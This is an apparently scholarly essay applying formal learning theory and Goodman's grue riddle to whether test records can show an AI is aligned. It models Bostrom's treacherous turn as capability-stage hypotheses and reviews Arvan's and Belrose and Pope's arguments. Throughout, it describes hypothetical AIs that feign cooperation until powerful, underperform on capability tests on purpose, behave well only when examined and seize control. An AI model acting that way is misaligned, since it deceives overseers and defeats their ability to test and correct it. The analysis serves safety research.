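# Formal learning theory and whether behaviour can show that an AI is aligned

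## What are aligned and treacherous hypotheses, and how does learning theory model them?

Formal learning theory is a mathematical branch of epistemology. It studies which questions an inquirer can answer from a growing body of observations, by which methods, and how efficiently. Its standard questions include whether all ravens are black and whether all emeralds are green, but the theory applies to any question with a list of possible answers and evidence that bears on them.

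AI developers face a question of this form whenever they finish testing a system. If the system has behaved well in every test so far, do they have grounds to expect good behaviour from the next, more capable version, and from the versions after that?

### The treacherous turn

Ordinary engineering practice suggests that an AI's behaviour in tests can show whether it is safe. The philosopher John Danaher, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), called this reasoning the "safety test objection" to predictions of AI catastrophe. According to the objection, developers can test an AI in a confined environment before releasing it, as makers of self-driving cars do, and rigorous tests should ensure that the AI poses no grave threat.

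Danaher was discussing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which contains a story in which this procedure fails. In the excerpt published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, AI systems drive trucks and fly military drones, and they have fewer accidents as they improve. People infer from real data that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a more general AI in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world, and its behaviour gives them more confidence as it becomes more intelligent. The researchers let it out, with disastrous results.

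Bostrom called this pattern the treacherous turn. He described a pivot point: "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". While the AI is weak, it cooperates, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and starts to reshape the world according to its own values.

Bostrom, quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, argues that sandbox tests would miss this because friendly and unfriendly AIs have the same reason to behave nicely in the sandbox, which is to be released. An unfriendly AI that understands its situation will show its aims only when human opposition no longer matters. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, ties the change to a level of capability. Below that level, an agent does best by trading with others and accepting correction, but above it, the agent can take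 what it wants by force and resist being shut down.

Waiting for strength is only one route to a treacherous turn. Bostrom also describes an AI that does not mind being destroyed, because it expects its programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It might malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure trust their next design more. In another of his examples, the AI does not deceive anyone early on. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for a long time the best means it can find is to be helpful and make money. Then it becomes clever enough to work out that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this goal better.

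The electrode case is an example of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, named "context disasters", in which good behaviour during development fails to carry over to good outcomes once the AI is more powerful. In his rough formal version, U is the quantity the AI maximises and V measures what humans value, with V = 0 if nobody ever runs the AI. While the AI is weak, it can find only the policies in some narrow set. The policy in that set with the highest U also has V above zero, so people are pleased with the result. Later the AI, still maximising U, can search a wider set, where the policy with the highest U has V below zero. In a treacherous turn in the strategic sense, the AI also expects this bad outcome while it is still weak, and its programmers do not.

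Yudkowsky also explains why statistics alone cannot show that a strong AI will behave as a weak one did. Random draws from a barrel support conclusions about further draws from that barrel. They support conclusions about a second barrel only if the two are alike, and a weak AI and a strong one may be different barrels. Yudkowsky accepts that the same doubt could be raised about anything, since logic also allows treating electrons before and after 1 January 2017 as two barrels. Nobody worries about the electrons because nobody has a specific reason to expect them to differ, but there are specific reasons to expect a difference between weak and strong AI, including the treacherous turn.

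Danaher found the position coherent but thought it had serious consequences. If Bostrom is right, no amount of empirical evidence seems able to rule out a future treacherous turn, and an existing AI could be hiding its aims now. Danaher guessed that Bostrom would allow a large body of good evidence to lower the probability of a turn, but noted that the chapter doesn't say so. "Rule out" could mean proving the turn impossible, reaching the right answer without proof, or making the turn improbable. Learning theory distinguishes these meanings with tools developed partly in response to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds.

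### Goodman's grue

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman examined attempts to define when an observation confirms a general hypothesis. In *The New Riddle of Induction* he pointed out that only some generalisations gain support from their instances. Observing that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, but observing that one man in a lecture room is a third son does not make it more credible that the other men in the room are third sons.

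Goodman then showed how deep the difficulty is by inventing the colour word *grue*. Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or blue and not examined before t. If all emeralds are grue, the ones examined before t are green and the rest are blue, so no emerald has to change colour. Suppose it is not yet t and every emerald examined so far has been green. Then every one of them has also been grue, so by the proposed definition they confirm "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet the two hypotheses predict different colours for the next emerald first examined at t or later.

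"Grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a time, though that is most people's first objection. Goodman answered it by adding a partner, *bleen*, which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so which word's definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts from.

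The hypothesis "this AI behaves well until it is capable enough to defect" is to "this AI behaves well" roughly as grue is to green, because every good test result is an instance of both. The AI case is worse than Goodman's in one respect. People ignore grue in daily life without loss, and no one has offered a reason why emeralds should turn out blue from some date on, whereas Bostrom offers a reason why a capable AI might act differently from a weak one. The hypothesis that the AI will defect therefore cannot be dismissed as a trick of vocabulary.

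Goodman's riddle has one unspecified time t. Schulte (2001), in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, turned it into a family of rival hypotheses, one for each critical time. If the examinations are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, "All emeralds are grue(t)" means that the emerald examined at time n is green if n is less than t, and blue otherwise. So grue(1) means blue, and grue(4) fits three green emeralds followed by blue ones forever. Goodman asked which hypotheses their instances confirm. Schulte instead asked which rule for choosing among hypotheses will lead an inquirer to the true one, and how much time and how many changes of mind that will take.

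That way of judging induction goes back to the American philosopher Charles Peirce, who defended induction in the nineteenth century as a method that must eventually correct its own errors. Hans Reichenbach took up the idea in the 1930s. His *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction* argues that although no means is certain to produce the desired effect, people still do well to choose the means that induction recommends, as a driver does in turning the wheel. According to Schulte's *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* (2005), Reichenbach's student Hilary Putnam made this into a general framework in the 1960s, and the cognitive scientist Mark Gold independently reached the same idea while studying how anyone could learn a language from examples. Kevin Kelly and Clark Glymour then brought the mathematics to the philosophy of science. Their *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*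 (1989) worked out when inquiry can answer every clear question put to it. Kelly's *Reichenbach, induction, and discovery* describes the resulting theory as a fusion of Reichenbach's standards with the techniques of logic and the theory of computation. Schulte added the analysis of speed and stability that applies to grue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) distinguishes this tradition from "probably approximately correct" learning, the statistical theory that Leslie Valiant founded in 1984 and that many computer scientists mean by "learning theory".

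### The capability-stage model

Schulte's papers are about emeralds, ravens and elementary particles. This report extends them to AI, except where a named source makes the connection.

Learning theory can model aligned and treacherous hypotheses by replacing time with capability, divided into levels numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, called capability stages. At each stage, developers test the system and record either "good" or "defection", where defection means behaviour that an aligned system would not show at that stage. Under the aligned hypothesis, A, the observation is good at every stage, which corresponds to "all emeralds are green". Under the treacherous hypothesis with threshold c, T(c), the observation is good at every stage below c and defection from c onwards, which corresponds to "all emeralds are grue(c)".

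| Hypothesis | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (aligned) | good | good | good | good | good |
| T(1) | defection | defection | defection | defection | defection |
| T(2) | good | defection | defection | defection | defection |
| T(3) | good | good | defection | defection | defection |
| T(4) | good | good | good | defection | defection |
| T(5) | good | good | good | good | defection |
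| T(6) | good | good | good | good | good |

The first and last rows are identical over the stages shown in the table. Five good stages rule out T(1) to T(5), but they are consistent with A and with T(6), T(7) and every later threshold.

Each row, continued without end, is a *data stream*, an infinite sequence of observations. Testers only ever have a finite record, the beginning of some stream. No laboratory will test infinitely many models, and the theory does not require one to. Lin, in *Convergence to the Truth*, makes this point about ravens. The endless stream of black ravens stands for a world in which every raven would be black however long the search went on. An inquirer in that world is still mortal and sees only finitely many ravens.

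*Background knowledge* is the set of data streams that the inquirer regards as possible. In the basic model it contains only A and every T(c), which excludes, for instance, a system that defects at stage 3 and behaves well again at stage 4. The theory's guarantees for a method cover only the streams in this set, so a tester who has left out the true stream has no guarantee. The set can also be smaller. Schulte treats a "one-shot" riddle with a single critical time, and versions with a finite list of critical times, in which an inquirer can wait for the last time on the list and then know the answer. For AI, nobody can name a stage after which treachery is impossible, so an infinite list of critical times is the natural starting point.

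A *method* is a rule that takes any finite record and gives either a *conjecture*, meaning one of the hypotheses, or a question mark, meaning that the inquirer suspends judgement. For Schulte, it does not matter how the inquirer arrives at the answer, or whether they fully believe a conjecture or only adopt it as a working assumption. A company's release procedure counts as a method if the test record determines its verdict.

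A *retraction* occurs when a method replaces a conjecture with a rival or with a question mark. Moving from a question mark to a first conjecture is not a retraction.

Three simple methods illustrate these terms. The natural projection rule gives "aligned" while every observation is good and switches to T(n) if the first defection comes at stage n. A cautious rule gives a question mark until a defection appears, then also gives T(n). A distrustful rule, modelled on what Schulte calls the gruesome rule, gives T(n+1) after n good stages, so it always predicts that the turn will come at the next stage.

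Suppose the truth is T(4). The natural rule gives "aligned" after stages 1, 2 and 3 and T(4) after stage 4, with one retraction. The cautious rule gives a question mark after each of the first three stages and then T(4), with no retractions. The distrustful rule gives T(2), T(3) and T(4) after stages 1, 2 and 3 and does not change after that. It makes two retractions but reaches the true hypothesis one stage before the others.

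Now suppose A is true. The natural rule is right from the start and never changes its answer. The cautious rule never gives an answer. At every stage, the distrustful rule predicts a defection at the next stage, but none ever occurs. Even so, a user of the natural rule never has a record that proves the rule right.

### What the model assumes

In Goodman's riddle, t is a date on the calendar, but it is not obvious that an AI's abilities fall into a single order as dates do, since a system may improve at programming and not at persuasion. On Bostrom's account, the AI strikes when human opposition would be ineffectual, so better security could raise the threshold c without any change in the AI. The model also assumes that testers know which stage the AI has reached, but a strategic system might hide this from them. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of an expert pool player who loses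 a few games on purpose before a big bet. An AI that did the same in its capability tests would be at a higher stage than its results indicated, perhaps just below its threshold.

The model also assumes that the testers see the defection when the system reaches its threshold. Schulte explicitly makes the matching assumption about emeralds, reading "all emeralds" as "all examined emeralds". This does little harm for emeralds, because a stone's colour does not depend on whether anyone is looking at it. But an AI that can tell a test from real use may behave well in tests and badly in real use, and the testers would then record "good" in the table at a stage where the correct entry is "defection".

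The row for T(3) continues past stage 3, so the model also assumes that after a defection someone is still there to observe stage 4 and free to act on what they learned. A gemmologist who finds a blue emerald can correct a belief and carry on, but in Bostrom's story there may be no further observations after the first defection.

Each row also treats the stages as one system growing more capable, which is how Bostrom's sandboxed AI develops. Commercial developers more often train a new model for each release, so stages 1 to 5 may be five different models. A row can then express either of two hypotheses. The first is that a particular system would behave well however capable it became. A record of several stages is direct evidence about this hypothesis only if the system itself became more capable between stages, for example through further learning or better tools. The second is that the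 models produced by a particular training process behave well at every level of capability.

Emeralds are closer to the second kind, since each observation is of a new stone and the generalisation is about the whole class. But emeralds form by the same geological process each time, while developers change their data and methods with nearly every release. Five good models from five different recipes are weaker evidence about a sixth than five from one recipe would be. The models in a row may also not be independent of one another. Bostrom describes an AI that malfunctions in a reassuring way to benefit its successors, which would make it an early entry in the table that acts to change how people treat a later one.

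Strict alignment at every stage is an idealisation. If every mistake counted as a defection, the aligned hypothesis would already be false for every system in use. Bostrom's story opens with a driverless truck that crashes and a drone that kills civilians, both through errors of judgement rather than treachery. Testers therefore need a way to tell incompetence from defection, which will often be hard in practice. They also have to reduce thousands of trials at each stage to one verdict, although a real system might defect in only a tiny fraction of them.

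A more realistic hypothesis would allow some lapses, but it would be harder to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the claim that all but finitely many swans are white. No finite number of black swans contradicts the claim, because they could all be exceptions. Likewise, no finite record of defections would contradict the claim that an AI behaves well at all but finitely many stages, whereas a single clear defection contradicts A.

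## What can a finite record settle, and what can only an endless one settle?

Danaher read Bostrom as implying that no amount of evidence could rule out a later treacherous turn. In the capability-stage model, this is true if "rule out" means proof from a finite record, but not if it means eventually reaching the right answer and keeping it.

A finite record is *consistent* with a hypothesis if some possible stream begins with that record and makes the hypothesis true. Otherwise the record *contradicts* the hypothesis. A record *entails* a hypothesis if it contradicts every rival that background knowledge allows. A hypothesis is *verifiable* if, whenever it is true, some finite record will entail it, and *refutable* if, whenever it is false, some finite record will contradict it. A hypothesis is *decidable* if it is both verifiable and refutable.

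### Proof from a finite record

The aligned hypothesis A is refutable. If A is false, some T(c) must be true, because the basic model contains only A and the hypotheses T(c). The testers will then record a defection at stage c, which contradicts A.

But A is not verifiable. Suppose A is true and the testers have seen n good stages. T(n+1) predicts the same n observations, so the record does not entail A. Since this holds for every n, no finite record entails A.

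Each individual threshold hypothesis T(c) is decidable, by stage c at the latest. For example, T(4) is false if a defection appears before stage 4 or if stage 4 is good. The only other possible record is three good stages followed by a defection at stage 4. This rules out every hypothesis except T(4), because A and the higher thresholds predict a good stage 4, and the lower thresholds predict an earlier defection.

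"Treacherous at some threshold" is the denial of A. Unlike A, it is verifiable, because the first defection would prove it. But it is not refutable, because even if A is true, no record the testers ever hold will rule out treachery at a later threshold. Testers can rule out any particular threshold by waiting for it, but they cannot rule out all of them unless they know which is the highest.

Refutability in this sense is stricter than the falsifiability that Karl Popper demanded of scientific statements, which requires only that a statement could conflict with some conceivable observation, not that testing will expose it if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with an example about ravens, which can be adapted to AI. The hypothesis "the system behaves well at stage 1 and defects at some later stage" passes Popper's test because a defection at stage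 1 would conflict with it. Yet if the system is in fact aligned, the hypothesis is false and no finite record will ever contradict it.

### Why verifiable hypotheses behave like open sets

If each hypothesis in a set is verifiable, so is the claim that at least one of them is true, because a record that entails one of the hypotheses also entails that claim. This holds even for an infinite set. "Treacherous at some threshold" is therefore verifiable, because it is the claim that at least one of T(1), T(2), T(3) and so on is true.

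Joining verifiable hypotheses with "and" is guaranteed to give a verifiable hypothesis only if there are finitely many of them. If two verifiable hypotheses are both true, the inquirer can wait until both have been proved. With infinitely many, there may be no stage by which all of them have been proved. For example, "the system behaves well at stage n" is verifiable for each n, but the conjunction of all these claims, A, is not.

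These are also the rules for open sets in topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness and limits without using distances. Any union of open sets is open, and so is the intersection of finitely many. The empty set and the whole space are also open, as contradictions and tautologies are trivially verifiable. The complement of an open set is closed, just as the denial of a verifiable hypothesis is refutable.

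The basic model can be pictured on a number line, with A at 0 and each T(c) at 1/c, so that T(1) is at 1, T(2) at one half and T(3) at one third. A record of n good stages leaves exactly the points below 1/n. Testing is like measuring an unknown number with ever finer instruments. If the number is one quarter, some measurement will separate it from all the other points. If the number is 0, every measurement leaves infinitely many positive points possible, because the points get arbitrarily close to 0. Genin and Kelly, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that a hypothesis in A's position "faces the problem of induction" with respect to its rival. A faces this problem with respect to "treacherous at some threshold", but no T(c) faces it with respect to A.

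This asymmetry does not depend on vocabulary. A speaker of Goodman's grue-bleen language would describe the same streams in different words, but a given record would still contradict the same hypotheses.

### Convergence in the limit

Since no record can prove A, an inquirer who wants the right answer when A is true has to go beyond the evidence. Learning theory defines success for such an inquirer in terms of convergence. A method *converges* to the true hypothesis on a stream if, from some stage on, it always gives that hypothesis. A method is *reliable* if it does this on every stream that background knowledge allows. It can reach its final answer without any sign that it has done so. Schulte quotes the philosopher William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the truth.

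The natural projection rule is reliable in the basic model, where the only possibilities are A and T(c) for some c. If A is true, the rule is right from the start. If T(c) is true, the rule switches to T(c) at stage c, and all later observations agree with T(c).

The cautious rule, which never goes beyond the evidence, is not reliable, because it fails to converge if A is true. In learning theory, this does not make the cautious inquirer irrational, since the next stage might bring a defection however many good ones came before. It means only that an inquirer who waits for proof will never answer the question if the system is aligned.

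According to Schulte, an agent can stay sceptical for as long as she pleases and still be reliable, provided she does not stay sceptical for ever. A laboratory that suspends judgement for the first ten stages, or the first thousand, and then follows the natural rule will still converge.

Given the background knowledge, a tester who uses the natural rule can know that it will eventually reach the truth. But after twenty good stages, she still does not know whether its final answer will be "aligned".

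According to Schulte's Proposition 10, a question has a reliable method that never retracts a conjecture if and only if, on every possible stream, some finite record together with background knowledge entails the correct answer. If such a record always arrives, an inquirer can wait for it before making a conjecture. Conversely, suppose that on some stream no finite record, even with background knowledge, entails the answer. A reliable method must still settle on the correct answer, so at some stage it conjectures that answer without proof. Some other possible stream begins with the same record but makes the conjecture false. On that stream, the method must retract the conjecture or fail.

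In the basic model, no finite record proves A, even when A is true. Every reliable method must therefore conjecture "aligned" after some number n of good stages, while T(n+1) is still possible. A laboratory that wants to be sure of eventually recognising an aligned system must accept that it may later withdraw a verdict of "aligned". The natural rule never needs more than one such retraction.

### Which questions have a reliable method?

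Kelly's characterization theorem gives the condition for a question to be solvable. Suppose the possible answers are mutually exclusive, cover every possible stream, and are finite or countable in number, meaning that they can be numbered with whole numbers. Then a reliable method exists if and only if each answer is a finite or countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kelly's 1996 book for the proof.

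If every answer divides into refutable pieces, an inquirer can put all the pieces in one numbered list and, after each observation, conjecture the answer that contains the first piece the record has not contradicted. At least one piece is true, and only finitely many false pieces come before the first true one. Each of those false pieces is refutable, so the record will eventually contradict it. Once all of them have been contradicted, the inquirer stays forever with the first true piece, which belongs to the true answer.

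Conversely, suppose a reliable method exists, and let H be one of the answers. For each n, consider the claim "from stage n on, the method always gives H". This claim is refutable, because if it is false, the method will give something else at some stage from n on, and the record at that stage will show this. If H is true, the method settles on H, so at least one of these claims is true. If one of the claims is true, the method settles on H, which must be true because the method is reliable. H is therefore equivalent to the disjunction of these claims.

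In the basic model, A and each T(c) are already refutable, so none of them needs breaking up. The theorem is more useful when testers allow for lapses. Suppose they know that either the defections or the good behaviour will eventually stop. As with the swans, neither answer is refutable, because any finite run of defections or of good behaviour could turn out to be the exceptions. An inquirer who keeps a first conjecture until the record contradicts it may therefore keep a false one for ever.

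A reliable method still exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one that changes its conjecture only when more than 70% of all observations so far favour the other side. This works because the exceptions eventually run out, so the share of observations favouring the true side eventually rises above 70% and stays there. Going by the most recent stage alone would also work. The theorem shows why such a method had to exist. "The defections will stop" is equivalent to "there will be at most 0 defections, or at most 1, or at most 2", and so on. Each of these claims is refutable, because one defection too many contradicts it. "The good behaviour will stop" can be divided in the same way.

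Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets proved a variant of the theorem in 2015 in which the pieces do not overlap. Each piece is then the conjunction of a verifiable and a refutable hypothesis. For example, "exactly two defections" combines "at least two", which the second defection verifies, with "at most two", which a third would refute.

### A question that defeats every method

The lapses example depended on knowing that one kind of behaviour would stop. Suppose instead that every sequence of good stages and defections is possible, including those that alternate for ever. Then no method can reliably determine, even in the limit, whether the system will defect finitely or infinitely many times.

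The proof constructs, for any given method, a stream on which that method fails. It is customary to think of an adversary who knows the method and chooses the observations one at a time:

1. Add good stages until the method conjectures "finitely many".
2. Add one defection.
3. Go back to step 1.

If the adversary gets stuck in step 1, it adds good stages for ever and the method never again conjectures "finitely many". The stream then contains only finitely many defections, so the method has failed to converge to the correct answer. If the adversary never gets stuck, every round adds a defection, so the stream contains infinitely many. But the method conjectured "finitely many" in every round, so it never settled on "infinitely many".

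The argument applies to any method, so more computing power or a cleverer rule would not help. An inquirer also cannot settle for the best unreliable method, because Schulte proved that every unreliable method is dominated, meaning that some other method converges on all the same streams and at least one more. If a method fails on some stream, it can be amended to give the correct answer for that stream as long as the record matches it. Every other stream departs from this one at some stage, and from then on the amended method does what the old one did, so it still succeeds wherever the old one succeeded. For the question of whether there are finitely or infinitely many defections, the adversary can defeat each amended method with a different stream, so these improvements never end.

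The inquirer can still achieve a one-sided success by conjecturing "finitely many" after each good stage and "infinitely many" after each defection. If there are finitely many defections, this rule converges to the truth. If there are infinitely many, it keeps returning to the truth but stays there only if the good stages stop. This result is consistent with the theorem, because "finitely many" is equivalent to a countable disjunction of refutable claims of the form "at most n", but "infinitely many" is not equivalent to any countable disjunction of refutable claims.

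The adversary is only a device of the proof, and the streams it constructs may never occur. But an AI that could see its testers' verdicts might produce one by behaving well until they trusted it, defecting once, and repeating the cycle.

In the table, "any" means that every sequence of good stages and defections is possible.

| Question about the AI | Possible streams | Can a finite record prove "yes"? | Can a finite record prove "no"? | Does a reliable method exist? |
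|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it behave well at stage 5? | any | yes | yes | yes |
| Is its threshold exactly c? | basic model | yes | yes | yes |
| Does it defect at some stage? | basic model or any | yes | no | yes |
| Does it behave well at every stage? | basic model or any | no | yes | yes |
| Does it defect at most n times? | any | no | yes | yes |
| Does it defect exactly n times (n at least 1)? | any | no | only if it defects more than n times | yes |
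| Do its defections stop? | either the defections or the good stages stop | no | no | yes |
| Do its defections stop? | any | no | no | no |

The last two rows contain the same question. Only the background knowledge differs.

### Arvan's impossibility argument

In the Scientific American opinion piece *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), the philosopher Marcus Arvan used a Goodman-style argument against the whole project of aligning AI. The piece presents his proof to general readers; he had already published it in the journal *AI & Society*.

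Arvan starts from the practically infinite number of situations a large language model could be in. Any test covers a tiny part of them, and no test has covered an AI with real power over humanity, because no AI has had such power. Arvan then compares two functions that a model might have learned: to tell humans the truth, and to tell humans the truth until it gains power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Both fit all the data from before that date, as do infinitely many other misaligned functions. Arvan concludes that no research, including research into a model's internal workings, can establish before it is too late whether the model will misbehave.

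This is correct as a claim about proof. The same reasoning, with capability stages instead of dates, shows that A is unverifiable. The date in Arvan's example has since passed, and no AI took power over humanity at that midnight. The evidence eliminated that treacherous hypothesis, as it does each T(c) in turn, but it did not eliminate hypotheses with later dates.

Arvan also says that nobody can *reliably* extrapolate from safety tests. In learning theory's sense of "reliably", this does not follow from the fact that infinitely many misaligned hypotheses fit the results. Infinitely many also fit any clean record in the basic model, yet the natural projection rule is reliable there. The number of possible answers doesn't determine how hard a question is. A reliable method exists for the question about thresholds, which has infinitely many possible answers, but not for the question of whether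 there are finitely or infinitely many defections, which has only two.

Arvan has a stronger argument about identifying the exact function that a model has learned. There are only countably many finite records, so a method can give at most countably many different answers. If there are uncountably many possible functions, no method can find the right one in every case. But testers who ask whether a system will ever defect need only a yes or a no, and there is a reliable method for answering that question even when every sequence of good stages and defections is possible.

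This reply has two limits. The natural rule corrects itself only after a defection appears, which is too late if the defection is the disaster. It also needs the decisive situation to come up eventually. If a misaligned function differs from the aligned one only in situations that nobody ever observes, no method can tell them apart. Arvan's example of power over humanity raises both problems.

If the argument defeats safety testing, it also defeats Arvan's proposed remedy, which is to deal with AI as societies deal with people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. The evidence that an AI responds to deterrence is also a finite record, and that record fits equally well with an AI that will respond only until it is strong enough not to.

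### Does counting functions give a probability?

In *AI & Society* Arvan also concludes that misalignment is vastly more probable than alignment whatever the evidence, because far more misaligned functions than aligned ones fit the data. This step fails even in the basic model. Probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot be spread equally over A, T(1), T(2) and so on without end. Equal shares would add up to infinity if they were above zero, and to zero if they were zero. Some hypotheses must therefore get more than others, and counting does not determine which. One permissible assignment gives A a probability of 1/2, T(1) 1/4, T(2) 1/8 and so on, while another gives A one in a million.

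The nearest thing to a published reply to Arvan is Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), which appeared before his article and responds to the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith had argued that many more goals would lead a model to scheme than not, so training should be expected to produce schemers, other things being equal. Belrose and Pope constructed a parallel argument with a false conclusion. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network on 992 four-digit addition problems out of 100 million. The number of functions that fit those 992 problems perfectly has more than 430 million digits, and practically all of them get most of the other sums wrong. Such networks learn to add, even though the counting argument implies that they should learn one of the functions that get most other sums wrong.

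Networks can represent the bad functions, which fit the training data but do badly elsewhere. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to behave this way. On new data, these networks scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, while a network trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5%. Training evidently favours some functions heavily over others, so counting the functions of each kind tells us little about which kind it will produce.

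I would not rely too much on the addition example, because the new sums resemble the old ones, while a treacherous turn would happen in circumstances unlike those of training.

Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that training performance predicts test performance well even when the test data look fairly different from the training data. But none of those tests gave a model a strategic reason to change its behaviour.

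A later forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, approaches the problem through Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is one third if "random" means choosing two endpoints on the circle, one half if it means choosing a point along a radius, and one quarter if it means choosing the chord's midpoint anywhere inside the circle. The question has no answer without a description of the process that picks the chord, and the post's author thinks the same of questions about a "random" AI's goals. A commenter objected that friendly goals would have a tiny share on almost any way of dividing up the possibilities, unless someone rigged the division in their favour. The author replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal as clever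 as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still allows that counting provides some evidence, which Belrose and Pope deny. On either view, the probability depends mainly on what training selects for, which a count of functions leaves out.

### Detecting errors in a model's outputs

Computer scientists have recently applied limit learning directly to language models, starting from a problem that Gold posed in the 1960s. A "language" here is a set of strings. A learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the true one. It sees the true language's strings one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every string eventually appears. The learner must converge to the right candidate from positive examples alone, without ever being told that a string does *not* belong. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages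 allow this, and few do.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, set an easier task than identifying the true language. From some point on, the learner must produce only new strings that belong to that language. They proved that this is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages. Their algorithm moves towards narrower candidate languages, and after some finite time every candidate it might use is contained in the true language, so any string it generates from them is valid. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) calls the result surprising, given how negative the results for identification are.

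Checking a model's outputs for hallucinations is as hard as identification. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, let K be the set of true statements and G the set of statements a model would produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. At each step, a detector receives one more true statement, can query whether particular statements are in G, and outputs a guess about whether the model hallucinates. Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can converge to the right verdict for every K in a collection, and every G, if and only if the collection is identifiable in Gold's sense.

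We can turn an identifier into a detector by checking a growing list of statements for any that are in G but not in the identifier's current guess at K. Once the guess is right, any hallucination will turn up on the list. We can also turn a detector into an identifier. We present each candidate language that fits the examples so far to the detector as if it were a model's output, and choose the first in which the detector finds no hallucinations. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks some true statement. Candidates that contain all the truths and some falsehoods always fit the examples, but the detector eventually flags them as hallucinating.

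Suppose, for example, that the candidates for K are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive whole numbers, and that the model would produce every number. An adversary shows the detector 1 repeatedly until it gives the verdict "hallucinates", then 2 until it gives that verdict again, then 3, and so on. If the detector eventually stops giving the verdict, the adversary repeats the same number for ever, so K is a finite set and the model does hallucinate. Otherwise every number appears, so K contains them all and the model does not hallucinate, but the detector gives the verdict infinitely often. The same argument applies to the question about infinitely many defections.

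Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which each candidate language consists of the multiples of some number, and they state that no detector exists for this collection. That seems to be a mistake, though it doesn't affect their theorem. A learner can guess the greatest common divisor of the examples so far, which is correct once the number itself has appeared. The collection is therefore identifiable, and by their own theorem a detector exists.

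Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection in the limit becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector eventually sees every statement, true or false, with a correct label. Their detector answers "does not hallucinate" until it finds a statement labelled "false" that the model would produce, and answers "hallucinates" from then on. This is the natural projection rule in another setting.

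The reason is that a finite record of positive examples alone can't prove a statement false unless the list of candidates rules it out. A statement that hasn't appeared may be false, or it may appear later. Labels make the truth of each statement decidable, so "the model produces some false statement" is verifiable and "the model produces no false statement" is refutable, as A is.

Karbasi and colleagues take their theorem as support for training on human feedback, in which people mark bad outputs as bad. The theorem supports this only loosely, because it requires that every statement eventually receive a correct label, while real feedback covers a small sample and contains mistakes. They leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether noisy labels would be enough. They also assume that G is fixed and that the detector gets truthful answers about what G contains. A model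 that behaves differently under examination would not provide such answers.

In the capability-stage model, testers label each stage "good" or "defection", and A is refutable only because they can tell the two apart. A reviewer who has seen plenty of sound code but cannot tell whether an unfamiliar program hides a back door is closer to the detector without labels. That reviewer may observe a defection and still have no record that contradicts A.

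## Why do efficient methods project green and not grue?

A reliable method must eventually converge to the truth, but it can conjecture almost anything before then. After each of the first thousand good stages, a laboratory could predict a defection at the next stage, then follow the natural projection rule from stage 1,001 and still converge to the truth on every possible stream. Real testers only ever have short records, so the guarantee of convergence gives them no reason to prefer "aligned" to "treacherous".

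### Salmon's objection

The philosopher Wesley Salmon raised this difficulty against his teacher Reichenbach. In *The Problem of Induction*, Salmon recounts how Reichenbach compared induction with rivals such as crystal gazing. If nature is uniform enough, induction will work, while crystal gazing may or may not. If nature is not uniform, induction will fail, but so will crystal gazing, because a gazer who kept being right would be a uniformity that induction could exploit by trusting the gazer. Reichenbach concluded that people have nothing to lose by using induction.

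Salmon thought this was the most promising answer to the problem of induction, but he found that a precise version of it justifies far too many rules equally well. Reichenbach's rule estimates the long-run frequency of an outcome by its frequency so far. If a coin has landed heads 60 times in 100 tosses, the estimate is 0.6. Another rule adds 20/n to this figure after n tosses, so its estimate after 100 tosses is 0.8. The addition shrinks towards zero as the tosses continue, and after a million it is only 0.00002. The two rules therefore converge to the same value, and Reichenbach's argument supports both.

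Reichenbach knew that infinitely many rules shared this property, but he preferred his own because it was the simplest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, Salmon objected that simplicity could settle the matter only if the rules were empirically equivalent, and they are not. He looked for further conditions that only Reichenbach's rule would meet: estimates must never be negative, the estimates for all possible outcomes must add up to 1, and the result must not depend on the language that describes the evidence. Ian Hacking then showed that conditions of this kind single out Reichenbach's rule only if we also assume that the order of the observations makes no difference. Salmon did not think a defender of induction was entitled to assume this, since it is a factual claim about the world. The assumption is even worse for AI, because a treacherous turn is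 a difference between early and late observations, and assuming that order doesn't matter rules one out in advance.

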